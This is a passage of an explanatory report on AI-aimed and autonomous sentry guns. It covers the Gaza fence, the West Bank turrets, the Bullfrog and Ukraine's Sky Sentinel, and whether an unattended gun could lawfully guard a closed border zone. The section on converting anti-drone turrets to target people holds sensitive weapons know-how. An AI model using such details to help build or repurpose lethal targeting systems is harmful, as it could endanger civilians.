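Some attackers wore Israeli uniforms, and Ynetnews' *Minute by minute* reports that from 7:30 helicopter and drone crews struggled to distinguish them from soldiers. Human control therefore did not rule out shooting the wrong person. But when helicopter pilots spotted a Humvee that attackers had stolen from the base, they held their fire because it might contain captives. A gun that detected only heat and movement would not have held fire for that reason, and one that recognised army vehicles might have let every stolen jeep through.

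A defender of autonomy could answer that the guns need not run autonomously all day. The observers already had a procedure for abandoning their positions, and it could have included switching the guns to autonomous mode for 30 minutes. This would have covered part of the first assault and ended well before the abductions. But it would have missed the second wave of attackers, at about 9:00, and could still have endangered the tank crews. It would also have been of little use if the operators had no time to switch modes.

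A gun that switched itself on whenever it lost its link would avoid that last problem, but it would be far more dangerous, because links also fail during floods, power cuts and careless digging. If each of 17 guns had lost contact once a year, there would have been 255 failures in the 15 years before the attack, almost all on days with no invasion. Each failure would have left a gun able to fire without an operator over land where farmers worked.

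Eviatar Matania, who founded Israel's national cyber directorate, told Globes that systems like these always need redundancy, so that no single weak point can bring everything down. For the guns, that could mean a second control room, well away from the first and with its own cable. If one were captured, operators in the other could view the images and decide whether to fire, rather than leaving that decision to software. Neither a second control room nor autonomy would protect the guns from drones, but a second room would keep a person in the loop when the situation at the border was most confused.

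### What Israel is rebuilding

In autumn 2026 the defence ministry began upgrading the fence. The Jerusalem Post's *Military begins installing new technology, infrastructure along Gaza border* reports that workers are strengthening the gates, preparing the ground to withstand floods and erosion, and adding secure openings through which troops can cross quickly. The ministry is also adding defences against low-flying drones, especially ones guided by fibre-optic cable, and preparing for new intelligence sensors.

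The drone defences address the clearest weakness of 2023. An Israeli company, Sentrycs, had an anti-drone system on the border that morning, with final tests due a few days later. Its vice president, who had a commercial interest in the product, said that it "could have been a game-changer".

According to the General Staff's investigations, the old fence had fulfilled its purpose of marking the border, delaying intruders and giving warning. It did give warning, but it caused little delay at Nahal Oz, where the attackers breached the secondary fence about four minutes after the first explosion at the main one.

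The army also plans a more advanced version of See-Shoot, according to Israel National News' *3 years after 10/7* (2026). The article does not mention whether the new guns will be able to fire without an operator. Automatic detection is already in use. The Jerusalem Post reported that ESC BAZ, an Israeli electronics company, has a surveillance system in service on the borders that uses AI to find and track people, though the system does not shoot.

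Some control rooms have moved further from the border, but others remain unfortified, and the army aims to fortify or relocate all of them. Observers will have weapons and learn to shoot. According to Ynet, observers from Nahal Oz now work at the Re'im camp. The camp is further from the fence, but attackers overran the divisional headquarters there in 2023. If the observers and the headquarters depend on the same communications, a single failure could still cut off both.

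Critics doubt that the army has learned enough. The Yeshiva World's *BORDER CONTROVERSY*, which relays another outlet's report, cites critics who argue that work on the fence is going ahead without a clear explanation of the doctrine it is meant to serve. It quotes an unnamed government official as saying, "We saw what the fence was worth on October 7." Yifat Ben Shoshan, a border resident who had warned for years about Hamas's exercises, told the journalist Avner Hofstein in October 2026 that she was not sure anyone had learned anything.

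The observers give mixed reports. Some told Ynet that the army now relies on them, but in August others said the situation was just like before the attack, in ערוץ 7's *ממש כמו לפני 7 באוקטובר* (2026). They said they saw suspects and Hamas fighters every day at the Yellow Line, the edge of the Israeli-held area inside Gaza, but troops had trouble getting permission to act. If they are right, better cameras and guns will not solve the problem, because the delay comes after observers have spotted the threat.

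On 23 November 2026, Arutz Sheva reported that a man from Yated, a village near the border, had filmed himself opening a gate in the fence and walking into Gaza. No soldiers were in sight. Work to strengthen the gates had begun weeks earlier. The army said it was investigating.

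## AI-aimed turrets since 2022

Operators on the Gaza fence aimed with a joystick, but since 2022 armies have begun using turrets with AI software that keeps the gun aimed at a person or drone and calculates where to shoot. A human picks the target, approves it or only watches. Israel mounted some of these turrets in the West Bank, the US Marine Corps chose one to shoot down drones, and Ukraine uses several kinds against Russian drones.

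### From a lock to a shot

The sentry guns of the 2000s compared heat and motion with stored templates. For learned recognition, engineers instead give a program a huge number of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its settings until it labels new ones correctly. The Bullfrog, an American turret, uses a database trained on millions of annotated images, according to Army Recognition's *US turns to AI-powered Bullfrog turret to address growing threat*. Programs trained this way cope better with odd angles and cluttered backgrounds, but their makers find it harder to predict how they will respond to anything unlike the training pictures.

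Once the program has found a target, it locks on, following the same object from one video frame to the next and turning the gun to match. It also has to aim ahead of anything that moves. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes about a second and a half to travel a kilometre, and a drone flying at 400 km/h covers more than 160 metres in that time. The software therefore estimates the drone's speed and course, allows for wind, and points the gun where the drone will be.

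A turret's mechanics have to be as good as its software. Engineers who built Ukraine's Sky Sentinel turret told Kabachynskyi, in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones*, that one millimetre of slack could cause an error of several dozen metres. The figure is plausible, since a millimetre of play 5 cm from a pivot moves the aim by 20 metres at a range of one kilometre.

A soldier with a rifle picks the target, aims and fires. The new turrets divide this work in different ways:

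| Turret | Who picks the target | Who aims | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Shooter, West Bank | Soldier | Software | Soldier presses a button; software completes its calculations before the shot |
| Bullfrog, with operator approval | Software proposes, operator approves | Software | Operator |
| Bullfrog, fully autonomous | Software | Software | Software, while a person can stop it |
| Ukrainian front-line turret | Software proposes, operator approves | Software | Operator, with one button |
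| Sky Sentinel | Software, using radar data | Software | Probably software, while an operator watches |

The West Bank turrets and a Bullfrog that waits for approval both keep a human in the loop, but in different roles. The soldier in the West Bank looks at a crowd and picks someone out. The Bullfrog's operator approves or rejects a target that software has already found, and may never look at anything the software ignored. An operator who recognises a friendly aircraft can still refuse, so TechSpot goes too far in arguing that the final button press "means little". Whether the operator recognises it in time depends on how many seconds they have and what they can see besides the software's picture.

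### Hebron and al-Aroub

By late September 2022 the Israeli army had put a remotely controlled turret above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, according to The New Arab's *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022). The turret could fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets. The army also mounted a pair of turrets on a guard tower overlooking the al-Aroub refugee camp. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company that makes aiming systems for small arms, built the turrets at both places. The soldiers who fired them sat inside a guard tower, much closer to their targets than the operators of the guns on the Gaza fence.

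The army called the Hebron turret a pilot project for dispersing crowds at a checkpoint where demonstrators and soldiers had clashed, according to VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*. The trial did not include live bullets, EurAsian Times reported, citing Haaretz. But some Palestinians have lost eyes to sponge-tipped bullets and others have died, according to ZNetwork's *Israel using Palestinians as lab rats with AI-powered gun at checkpoint*.

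Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that a person always decides who is a legitimate target. In an Associated Press report carried by Ynetnews, she said that soldiers could watch specific people in a crowd and lock the turret onto a particular body part. The gun fires only after the software has assessed distance, velocity and wind. The army argued that this let soldiers aim at "less sensitive" areas and avoid hitting bystanders.

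Better aim could make sponge-tipped bullets less dangerous, since they do the most harm when they hit the head, but it matters much less for tear gas, which spreads into homes however well a soldier aims the canister. People in al-Aroub complained that the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. "We don't open the window, we don't open the door," said Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper.

Residents also said that the turrets fired without warning. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, described clashes almost every night and called the gun "even faster than the soldiers". One would expect a gun aimed by software to be fast, so his account doesn't suggest that it picked its own targets. The tracking was automatic, but soldiers chose the targets and pressed the button. Some reports wrongly described the firing as autonomous too. OECD's *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at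 Hebron Checkpoint* (2022), an AI-generated summary, describes a system that "autonomously tracks and fires".

Issa Amro, a Palestinian activist who passed through the Hebron checkpoint every day, feared that the gun might malfunction, or that someone might hack or misuse it and nobody would answer for it. He also objected that the army was testing a weapon on civilians. This objection is hard to dismiss because the army itself said the system was being tested.

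Paul Scharre is a former US Army sniper who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He thought that guns with better aim and no emotions could reduce violence, but he said that without international rules, such systems would eventually use deadly force.

There is no confirmed report that this has happened with the West Bank turrets. In 2022 the army would not discuss plans to install them elsewhere. In a social-media post dated 22 November, Marques (2026) claims that Israel "is testing" remotely controlled guns with AI tracking in the West Bank. Marques gives no town or date for the tests, and everything described in the post matches the 2022 trial, so it may be old news. It is also unconfirmed whether the turrets at Hebron and al-Aroub are still in use.

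### Bullfrog

In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a gun turret made by the American company Allen Control Systems, for an air-defence system called L-MADIS. The system travels on two light vehicles and relies heavily on electronic warfare, such as jamming (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*). The gun gives the Marines another defence when jamming fails. The first contract, for a prototype, is worth $6.2 million, according to TechSpot. The US Army and Navy already use the turret, and in October 2025 the Army awarded a $1.5 million contract to fit it to two combat vehicles (Roaten, *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*).

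The version that Allen Control Systems linked to the Marine Corps deal carries an M240, a standard 7.62 mm machine gun. The turret weighs about 136 kg without ammunition and has an effective range of 800 metres. The company claims that shooting down a drone can cost as little as $10. At roughly a dollar a bullet, $10 buys less than a second of firing, so the figure is only right if the first short burst hits. It also excludes the price of the turret.

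Most evidence on the Bullfrog's performance comes from its maker, Allen Control Systems. The company reported several engagements with more than one drone at a Pentagon event in Indiana in August 2024. At an Army exercise in California in early 2025, the turret hit all seven drones that came within range, according to a press release summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *Allen Control Systems’ Bullfrog defeats drone swarm during US Army test*. This is a good result for a small test, though the count excludes any drones that stayed out of range.

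*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Tested by U.S. Military*, an OECD summary of press coverage from October 2025, mentions both successful shots and a jammed gun. Better software would not prevent every jam, and somebody has to go out to an unattended turret to clear it.

Army Recognition also gives a "false negative rate" of less than 2%, meaning the software misses fewer than two in every hundred targets. The false positive rate, or how often the software mistakes something else for a target, matters more to anyone standing nearby. A program could achieve a very low false negative rate by treating nearly everything as a drone.

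Accounts differ on how much the Bullfrog relies on a human operator. TechSpot reports that Allen Control Systems says an operator must give the command to fire, and concludes that the gun can't yet decide to kill someone on its own. But in its announcement of the 2024 tests, reproduced in Defense and Munitions' *Allen Control Systems successfully demonstrates Bullfrog counter-drone robotic gun system*, the company claimed that no other anti-drone system at the Pentagon could go from detection to "defeat" autonomously. Sengupta describes the Bullfrog as fully autonomous with a human on the loop.

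The most likely explanation, from Army Recognition, is that the turret has two modes. In the semi-autonomous mode a person approves each engagement, and in the fully autonomous mode a person only supervises. The company's statement about approval would then describe how customers are supposed to use the gun, and the boast would describe what it can do. Buyers of DODAAM's Super aEgis II also reportedly used it with less autonomy than it was capable of.

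TechSpot is also concerned that the gun may work against people. Footage published by the company shows it switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, with no visible software restriction to stop it from identifying people as targets. This is good evidence that the turret can aim at and track things on the ground. As with earlier sentry guns, however, a video of tracking does not establish that the autonomous mode works against people, and a restriction on firing might not be visible on screen.

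### Ukraine's guns against Russian drones

Russia launched about 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. That is about 230 a day, far too many to stop with missiles that can cost millions of dollars each. Until recently, Ukraine shot down most of them with small interceptor drones. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Russia began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones against Kyiv late in the summer of 2026, and that most interceptors are too slow to catch them.

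Sky Sentinel is an AI-aimed turret with a heavy machine gun on a rotating mount, and it costs about $150,000. By May 2025 a prototype had shot down four Shaheds, the Iranian-designed drones that Russia uses most. Its developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets, which would cost $1.5 million to $4.5 million. Kabachynskyi says that equipping a city this way costs less than a single interceptor missile from many traditional systems. Since some interceptors cost around $4 million, this is true for a small city that needs 10 turrets but not for one that needs 30.

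By early October 2026, at least 12 turrets were guarding Kyiv, some on bridges, and the government planned eight more for the surrounding region. On 5 October, the air force announced that the turrets had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5, one of Russia's most advanced models. Air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat had doubted that such guns could hit fast drones until he saw the results, according to Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*.

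In *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026), Ihnat puts the turrets' range at a little over a kilometre and adds that they need favourable conditions and a suitable angle of approach. The government's fundraising platform, UNITED24 (2026), which helped pay for the turrets, claims that they can detect targets even in difficult weather, but the US Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) lists bad weather as a weakness. The American paper is more believable on this point because it was not written to raise money for the turrets, and it reports the weakness while still recommending that the US Army adopt cheap automated guns of the same kind.

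At the end of October, Ukraine's defence ministry reported that turrets had shot down dozens of drones over Kyiv in a month. It also credited turrets in a private project with more than 60 targets. Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, points out that on 14 October the ministry had given the same figure as the total for all private teams, so the 60 may include drones that other weapons shot down. Even the larger claims are small compared with the roughly 7,000 drones Russia was launching across the country each month, though a dozen short-range guns could hardly have shot down more.

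It is less clear whether a person fires Sky Sentinel. Kabachynskyi wrote in UNITED24 Media in 2025 that, once the turret has radar data, it detects the target, tracks it, calculates the shot and fires "all on its own". According to the site's October 2026 article, the operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret handles the aiming and calculations. Both descriptions suggest a human on the loop, but the site is affiliated with the fundraising platform and had a reason to make the turret sound impressive. Ihnat said that AI had removed human error, which could refer to aiming alone. Sky Sentinel can probably fire by itself under supervision, but neither article establishes how crews in Kyiv set it.

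In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced another AI turret, for use near the front against FPV drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The software finds the drone and analyses its flight path, and the operator confirms the strike with one button, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered turret that can shoot down FPVs*. More than ten units were using it. The turret can also stop drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jamming hardly affects.

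A drone flying straight at a gun at 400 km/h crosses the last kilometre in nine seconds. An operator already watching the screen can press a button in that time, but may struggle if several drones arrive together.

Guns that fire only at drones can still endanger people. City officials warned residents to stay away from windows while the turrets were firing. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer, explained in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that wreckage falls after any interception and that a drone's warhead may explode at window height on the way down. He stressed that the turrets fire only into the air, but he did not mention the danger from bullets that miss and fall back to the ground. He also described a cloud of shrapnel around the target, but that fits cannons with exploding shells better than Sky Sentinel,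 which uses ordinary bullets.

### Turning an anti-drone gun on people

The guns on these anti-drone turrets could also be used against people. The M240 on the Bullfrog and the 12.7 mm M2 Browning on Sky Sentinel are ordinary machine guns that soldiers have long used that way. Aiming at someone walking would also be easier than aiming at a drone, since the person moves only about two metres while a heavy bullet travels a kilometre.

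Limited training data is also a weak barrier. A program trained only on images of drones and birds would not reliably detect people. But detecting people is among the most common tasks in computer vision, and free software already does it, so a developer could add a ready-made person detector to the turret. Data for training the program to tell civilians from fighters would be far harder to obtain, but the gun could fire without making that distinction.

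Some turrets would need more sensor work to find targets on the ground. Sky Sentinel starts with radar data, and radar finds an object in open sky more easily than a person walking between buildings. A ground version would have to search with its own cameras or depend on an operator to point it in the right direction. The Bullfrog seems to need less adaptation, since the company's footage already shows it tracking ground targets.

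A steel stop that kept the barrel well above the horizon could be a stronger safeguard, because it would prevent a turret from shooting at people on the same level, whatever its software did. An inspector could check the stop by looking at it, although the owner could remove it later. A stop might suit a gun on a bridge in Kyiv, though the gun would miss drones that come in very low. It would be useless at the front, where FPV drones often fly only a few metres above the ground and the turret has to fire almost level to hit them.

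For guns that can fire level, the main barriers to using them against people are therefore software restrictions and orders. A manufacturer could leave people off the software's target list or require an operator to approve any target on the ground. The owner might be able to lift either restriction with an update. Orders are even easier to change, though American policy has long treated human targets as a separate case.

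The firing mode also matters when soldiers aim an anti-drone gun at people. A gun that waits for a person's command is then a remote weapon station, which armies have had for years. If software chose the targets and fired, the gun would be an anti-personnel weapon like the first version of the Super aEgis II, with better target recognition. The Bullfrog reportedly has such a mode and can track targets on the ground, but no published source confirms that it can use that mode against ground targets.

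Smart Shooter's technology has already been used against both people and drones. The company built the turrets that fired gas and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinians in 2022. In February 2024, Dawn reported that Israeli soldiers in Gaza were using the company's AI sight on rifles and machine guns to shoot down drones. The sight, which a senior defence official said made every regular soldier a sniper, is just as useful against people.

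### Other borders

Few sentry guns have been documented on other borders. The Associated Press report in Ynetnews mentions remotely controlled guns used by American forces in Iraq and by various Syrian rebel groups, but it does not describe any of them as guarding a border. It also mentions an Israeli robotic vehicle with cameras and machine guns that patrols volatile borders, but this weapon is mobile.

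Turkey and India both have long fortified borders, but neither was among the producers of anti-personnel sentry guns that Boulanin and Verbruggen identified in 2017. Either country could have built or bought such guns since then, but a manufacturer's announcement would not be enough to prove it, as the confusion over South Korea's SGR-A1 shows.

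## Could an unattended gun lawfully guard a closed zone?

An army might fence off a strip of border, put up warning signs and switch a sentry gun there to autonomous mode. The mine treaties apply poorly to such a gun, so whether it may kill depends mostly on two more general bodies of law. Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers simply because they are enemy soldiers. Under human rights law, which governs policing, a state may kill someone only to stop a threat to life. A gun that fires at anyone who enters would almost always be unlawful under human rights law, and would be hard to justify under the law of armed conflict too.

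### Which law applies at a border

Brehm's Geneva Academy study treats the policing rules of human rights law as the default. The more permissive wartime rules cover a killing only if an armed conflict exists and the killing is part of the fighting. A gun at a power station, a prison or a peacetime border therefore falls under human rights law, even if soldiers own it.

Brehm and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that a war between states begins only when one of them intends to fight the other, so the gun would not start one by mistakenly shooting a neighbouring country's border guard. The neighbour might still reasonably take the shots for an attack and fire back.

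Korea is a harder and still unsettled case because it has an armistice but no peace treaty. One could argue that wartime rules still govern every shot across the line, but Brehm doubts that they apply so readily, even between states technically at war. ICRC guidance takes into account how much control a force has over the area, since soldiers who can arrest an intruder have less military need to kill him. But most experts at a 2012 ICRC meeting did not think control was decisive, and many looked mainly at whether the target was a fighter.

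In practice South Korea behaves more like a police force. Its troops broadcast a warning when North Korean soldiers approach the demarcation line inside the DMZ, fire warning shots if the soldiers cross, and then push them back, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026). This doesn't prove which law applies, because a government may order more restraint than the law requires so that a lost patrol doesn't restart a war. Still, replacing these troops with a gun that killed people for crossing would be much harsher than current practice.

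If a gun fires over a border, as Israel's do into Gaza, its owner may also deny having any human rights duties to people on the other side. The European Court of Human Rights has ruled both ways. In 2001 it held that people under NATO's bombs were outside the attacking states' jurisdiction, but in 2007 it held that Turkey had jurisdiction over people its helicopters had shot near the Iranian border, regardless of exactly where they had stood. Brehm finds it compelling that a state which watches people constantly and can shoot them at any moment has enough control over them to owe them protection. The court's rulings don't bind Israel or South Korea, but both countries have joined the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which forbids arbitrary killing.

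### The policing rules

A police officer may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort, and only against a particular person who the officer reasonably believes poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Crossing a line is not such a threat, so a gun may not kill trespassers to protect a warehouse, a pipeline or a palace. The "as if present" rule from the spring-gun cases leads to the same result.

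Replacing guards with a gun also removes one of the usual reasons for shooting. A guard who meets an armed stranger may fear for his own life, but if no guard is there, the stranger may not be threatening anyone. Brehm's point is sound, but it does not apply to every intruder. The attackers who crossed from Gaza on 7 October 2023 threatened people in the villages behind the fence.

The European court has also ruled on shootings at the ceasefire line that divides Cyprus, including that of a Cypriot border guard who had crossed the line to greet his Turkish counterpart. Brehm concludes from these judgments that soldiers must assess in each case whether lethal force is absolutely necessary, even if the person has ignored a warning, seems to have a weapon or wears an enemy uniform, but a gun in autonomous mode does not make this assessment.

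The court has not ruled out dangerous closed zones. Turkish forces had laid mines around one of their stations, and a boy named Erkan Erol lost a leg after following his sheep into the minefield. In its 2006 judgment, the court did not dispute that the mines were there to protect the station. The minefield had a fence and signs, and the villagers knew about it, but it lay on their grazing land, and the judges found these measures "clearly insufficient". By this reasoning, an army that installs a weapon that harms anyone who enters must actually keep out everyone it has no right to kill, which is hard to do with a fence.

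Even a gun that fired only at dangerous people would not satisfy Brehm, because they too have a right to life, and someone has to judge whether killing them is necessary at that moment. Brehm leaves open the possibility that police who have already decided to shoot a hostage-taker might let software choose the split second to fire, while they watch throughout.

A similar rule applies to prisoner-of-war camps. The Third Geneva Convention allows guards to shoot at escaping prisoners only as an extreme measure, and always after a warning. An authoritative 1960 commentary adds that even when a prisoner crosses the camp's "death line", "fire may not be opened automatically". This probably refers to guards with rigid orders, but the rule would plainly also exclude a gun that fired automatically at anyone crossing the line.

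### Four tests in wartime

Under the law of armed conflict, soldiers may shoot an enemy soldier who is asleep or walking away. A gun in autonomous mode could therefore lawfully kill some people who threaten nobody, but only if its use met four requirements.

The first is distinction. Attackers may target fighters but not civilians, unless the civilians are taking part in the fighting, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. A gun set to fire at any human figure treats everyone as a fighter. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the loop*, an influential defence of autonomous weapons, suggest an adjustable threshold of doubt, so that the software fires only when it is sure enough. This would help when the picture is blurred, but not when a farmer is in plain view, since a camera image cannot show whether he is a soldier. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also defends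 modern autonomous weapons against the objection that they cannot tell fighters from civilians, but grants that they have "very real limitations".

Proportionality is easier to satisfy. It requires that the civilian harm an attacker expects not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A machine gun firing into an empty field is unlikely to hit a bystander, so it meets this test more easily than a bomb would. But the commander has to make the comparison when switching the gun on, without knowing who will come.

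The legal case for autonomous mode is weakest on the duty to take precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and must call off an attack if they learn they were wrong about the target. A modern sentry gun has cameras and usually a link to an operator, and people on foot approach slowly, so it is nearly always feasible for someone to check the screen. Brehm argues that a state cannot remove people from the process and then use their absence as an excuse for not checking. An army would have a better excuse if the link had failed or hundreds of people were attacking at once.

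How often a person must check on the gun depends on what counts as one attack. If a new attack begins each time the gun picks out a person, the commander must apply the rules to each person, which leaves little use for autonomous mode. If switching the gun on begins a single attack that lasts until someone switches it off, one decision could cover everyone the gun picks out over several months. Brehm would require limits on area and time, and human control that is continuous or at least frequent. One of the lawyers Brehm cites would accept periodic checks without approval of each shot. That might work for an hour of fighting, but a weekly check would not protect a shepherd who arrives the day after it.

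The last requirement protects anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight. *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) includes in this group people in enemy hands, people left defenceless by wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, and people who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Armies also may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. A gun that kept firing at a human shape until the shape stopped moving would break these rules whenever its first burst wounded someone.

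### "Automatically an enemy"

The strongest argument for an autonomous gun is that if fences, mines and signs keep everyone but the enemy out of a zone, whoever is inside must be an enemy, so the gun only has to recognise a human being. "When you cross the line, you're automatically an enemy," said Samsung's Myung Ho Yoo. Velez-Green likewise wrote that the DMZ was so heavily fortified that there were no civilians in it, but he warned against using such guns on borders where most people crossing are not military threats.

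A person's location can be good evidence of who they are. A man firing from an enemy trench is almost certainly an enemy soldier, and no one expects an attacker to check his identity papers. The argument therefore depends on who enters the zone.

Civilians live in the DMZ. A photograph in AsiaOne's *South Korea says it fired warning shots* (2026) was taken from Tae Sung, a South Korean village inside the zone. More villages lie just south of the zone, in a belt that the public may enter only with permission. One has about 500 residents and a shuttle bus, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korean defector in custody after unauthorized entry* (2026).

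Defectors also cross the border between the Koreas. *NK soldier in custody after crossing border into S. Korea* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that four North Koreans, two soldiers and two civilians, crossed into the South between June 2025 and June 2026. One of the civilians came by the Han River estuary. *N. Korean Defections Raise Questions about Security, Loyalty* (Seldin, 2012) counted three defectors across the DMZ in three months. One of them reached a South Korean barracks unseen and knocked on the door, and soldiers there falsely claimed that a camera had spotted him (Fox News, 2014). Another had allegedly killed two of his superiors at a North Korean guard post before he crossed and indicated that he wanted to surrender (Los Angeles Times, *N. Korea soldier kills two superiors, crosses DMZ to S. Korea*, 2012).

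In December 2017, South Korean soldiers using surveillance equipment spotted a North Korean soldier walking towards them in thick fog. They held their fire, and he reached a guard post. Daily Maverick's *North Korean soldier defects to South* reports that they later fired about 20 rounds from a K-3 machine gun to warn off North Korean guards who seemed to be looking for him. The SGR-A1 usually carried the same type of gun. The K-3's human crew treated the defector and the guards differently, although all of them were North Korean soldiers near the same line.

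In September 2013 Nam Yong-ho, a 47-year-old South Korean in civilian clothes, tried to float across the Imjin River to North Korea. Soldiers shouted at him to turn back and fired warning shots. When he kept going, about 30 of them fired hundreds of bullets and killed him, according to VOA. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that a military official said the shooting was justified because nobody knew who the man was and he could have been a North Korean soldier. Under the wartime rules, that doubt was a reason to treat him as a civilian. A general insisted that the guards had followed protocol (South China Morning Post's *South Korean border guards fired hundreds of rounds at defector*). Practical Ethics' *A death on the border* found no plausible justification for the shooting.

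Nam's death is also a warning against relying on human control alone. Thirty people could see him, and they did roughly what a crude autonomous gun would have done. Human control protects someone like Nam only if the orders allow soldiers to use their judgement.

Being on the wrong side of the front-line fence is poor evidence that a person is an enemy soldier if someone with hand tools can get through it. In October 2026 a woman cut through the fence in several places and tampered with its sensors. Initial questioning found no sign of espionage, according to The Korea Times' *Woman in military custody over unauthorized entry into restricted front-line border area* (2026). A month later soldiers stopped another woman, a North Korean defector, about 200 metres from the fence as she headed north. Police were still questioning her about possible espionage the next day.

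Some crossings of the DMZ are hostile. In January 1968, 31 North Korean commandos crossed it and nearly reached the presidential residence in Seoul, intending to kill the president. Today most of the known crossings are by North Korean troops. The monthly figures in The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026) add up to about 90 incidents from August to November 2026. The North has been putting up fences and laying mines along the border, and many of these soldiers may have been doing that work. The soldiers who drew warning shots in August had probably been on patrol, and they went back.

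Under wartime rules, those soldiers would be lawful targets. But they mostly stay near the middle of the DMZ, and a warning can make them turn back. Some of the people who keep walking towards a South Korean post after a warning want to surrender there. A gun that warns everyone and then fires at anyone who keeps coming would therefore kill defectors but not the soldiers who turned back.

### A sum about false alarms

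The share of people in a zone who are hostile matters as much as the gun's accuracy. In an example with invented numbers, a gun detects 10,000 people, of whom 1% are hostile, and its software classifies both hostile and harmless people correctly 99% of the time. It flags 99 of the 100 hostile people, but it also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless people. Half of the people it flags are therefore harmless.

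If 90% of the people are hostile, the same gun does far better:

| Of 10,000 people detected | 1% hostile | 90% hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile people flagged | 99 | 8,910 |
| Harmless people flagged | 99 | 10 |
| Hostile people missed | 1 | 90 |
| Share of flagged people who are hostile | 50% | 99.9% |

This is why the closed-zone argument is attractive, and why a lawyer can conclude little from a maker's accuracy figure without knowing who enters the zone. Fewer harmless people enter the second zone, but each one who does runs the same 1% risk as in the first.

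The calculation also assumes that the share of people who are hostile is known. For the DMZ, that share depends on which law applies, so the choice of law has to come first. The share may well be above 90% if every North Korean soldier counts as hostile, but it is probably close to zero if only people who are about to kill someone count.

The 99% is just as uncertain, partly because the gun's software checks the same person many times as they approach. If each check carried an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, fifty checks would raise the risk to about 40%. The errors would actually be related, since whatever causes one false alarm will probably cause another, but a test on single pictures could still make the gun seem safer than it is.

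Finally, a person's legal status can change, so the gun may not shoot a hostile soldier once he drops his rifle and surrenders. Neither the wartime rules nor the policing rules set a percentage above which firing is allowed. Wartime rules allow for some honest mistakes by attackers who took proper precautions, while policing rules require a judgement about each person.

### Signs, loudspeakers and raised arms

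Police must normally give a warning before they fire. In war, attackers must warn civilians whom an attack may affect, if circumstances permit, but need not warn enemy soldiers. A sign or loudspeaker can help meet these duties, but neither makes it lawful to shoot a person who was protected before the warning.

Klaus-Dieter Baumgarten, the former head of East Germany's border troops, argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that the border mines had been inside military exclusion zones, behind high fences and clear warning signs, and that people who tried to cross knew the danger. His argument failed, as did similar ones from Streletz, Kessler and Krenz at the European Court of Human Rights.

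A loudspeaker improves on a sign because it can address the person who is there. But a deaf person will not hear it, a foreigner may not understand it, and someone who is badly frightened may run the wrong way. The software classifies all of them as failing to comply, whereas a guard might notice that the deaf person never turned towards the sound.

Software that recognises raised arms could save some soldiers who want to surrender. It would not help civilians, who are protected without surrendering, or people who are unconscious. The law also does not prescribe a gesture for surrender. A woman carrying a child cannot raise her arms without dropping the child. The North Korean soldier who ran across the line at Panmunjom in November 2017 had been shot in the shoulder and elbow by his own side, according to One Free Korea's *What’s extraordinary (and what isn’t) about a North Korean soldier’s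 defection* (2017). He might not have been able to raise both arms.

Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that the meaning of a surrender signal depends on context, and that recognizing one requires understanding what the person intends. He is less troubled by weapons that strike soon after launch, because their targets have little time to surrender anyway. A sentry gun, by contrast, may stand in the same place for months, and the people it detects may have half an hour to surrender.

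Developers could train a gun to detect more signals, such as a white cloth, a dropped rifle, a limp or a child in someone's arms. Current software could probably recognise many of these, and the gun would kill fewer people by mistake. But attackers would learn the signals too, and an army that feared a false surrender might set the gun to fire at anyone who came too close, even with raised arms.

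A guard deals with that risk by telling the person to stop and lie down while others come to search them. An unattended gun can hold its fire but cannot take a prisoner, so someone has to come soon to detain the person. Whoever does that could have been watching the screen and deciding whether to fire from the start.

### Where such a gun might be lawful

The most plausible lawful use is at a military base during heavy fighting, after civilians have left. The gun would cover a small area for a short time, and an officer would watch it and be able to stop it. Even there, Brehm is more comfortable with software that detects enemy tanks than software that detects human shapes. Schmitt and Thurnher give the examples of a tank formation in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. They accept that such weapons need limits on place and time, because few areas are always empty of civilians.

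In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. A border gun has a more immediate legal problem because it has to work every night for years, mostly in peacetime, and the next person through the fence may not be a soldier who has come to fight.

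## Why firing at people is judged differently from firing at missiles

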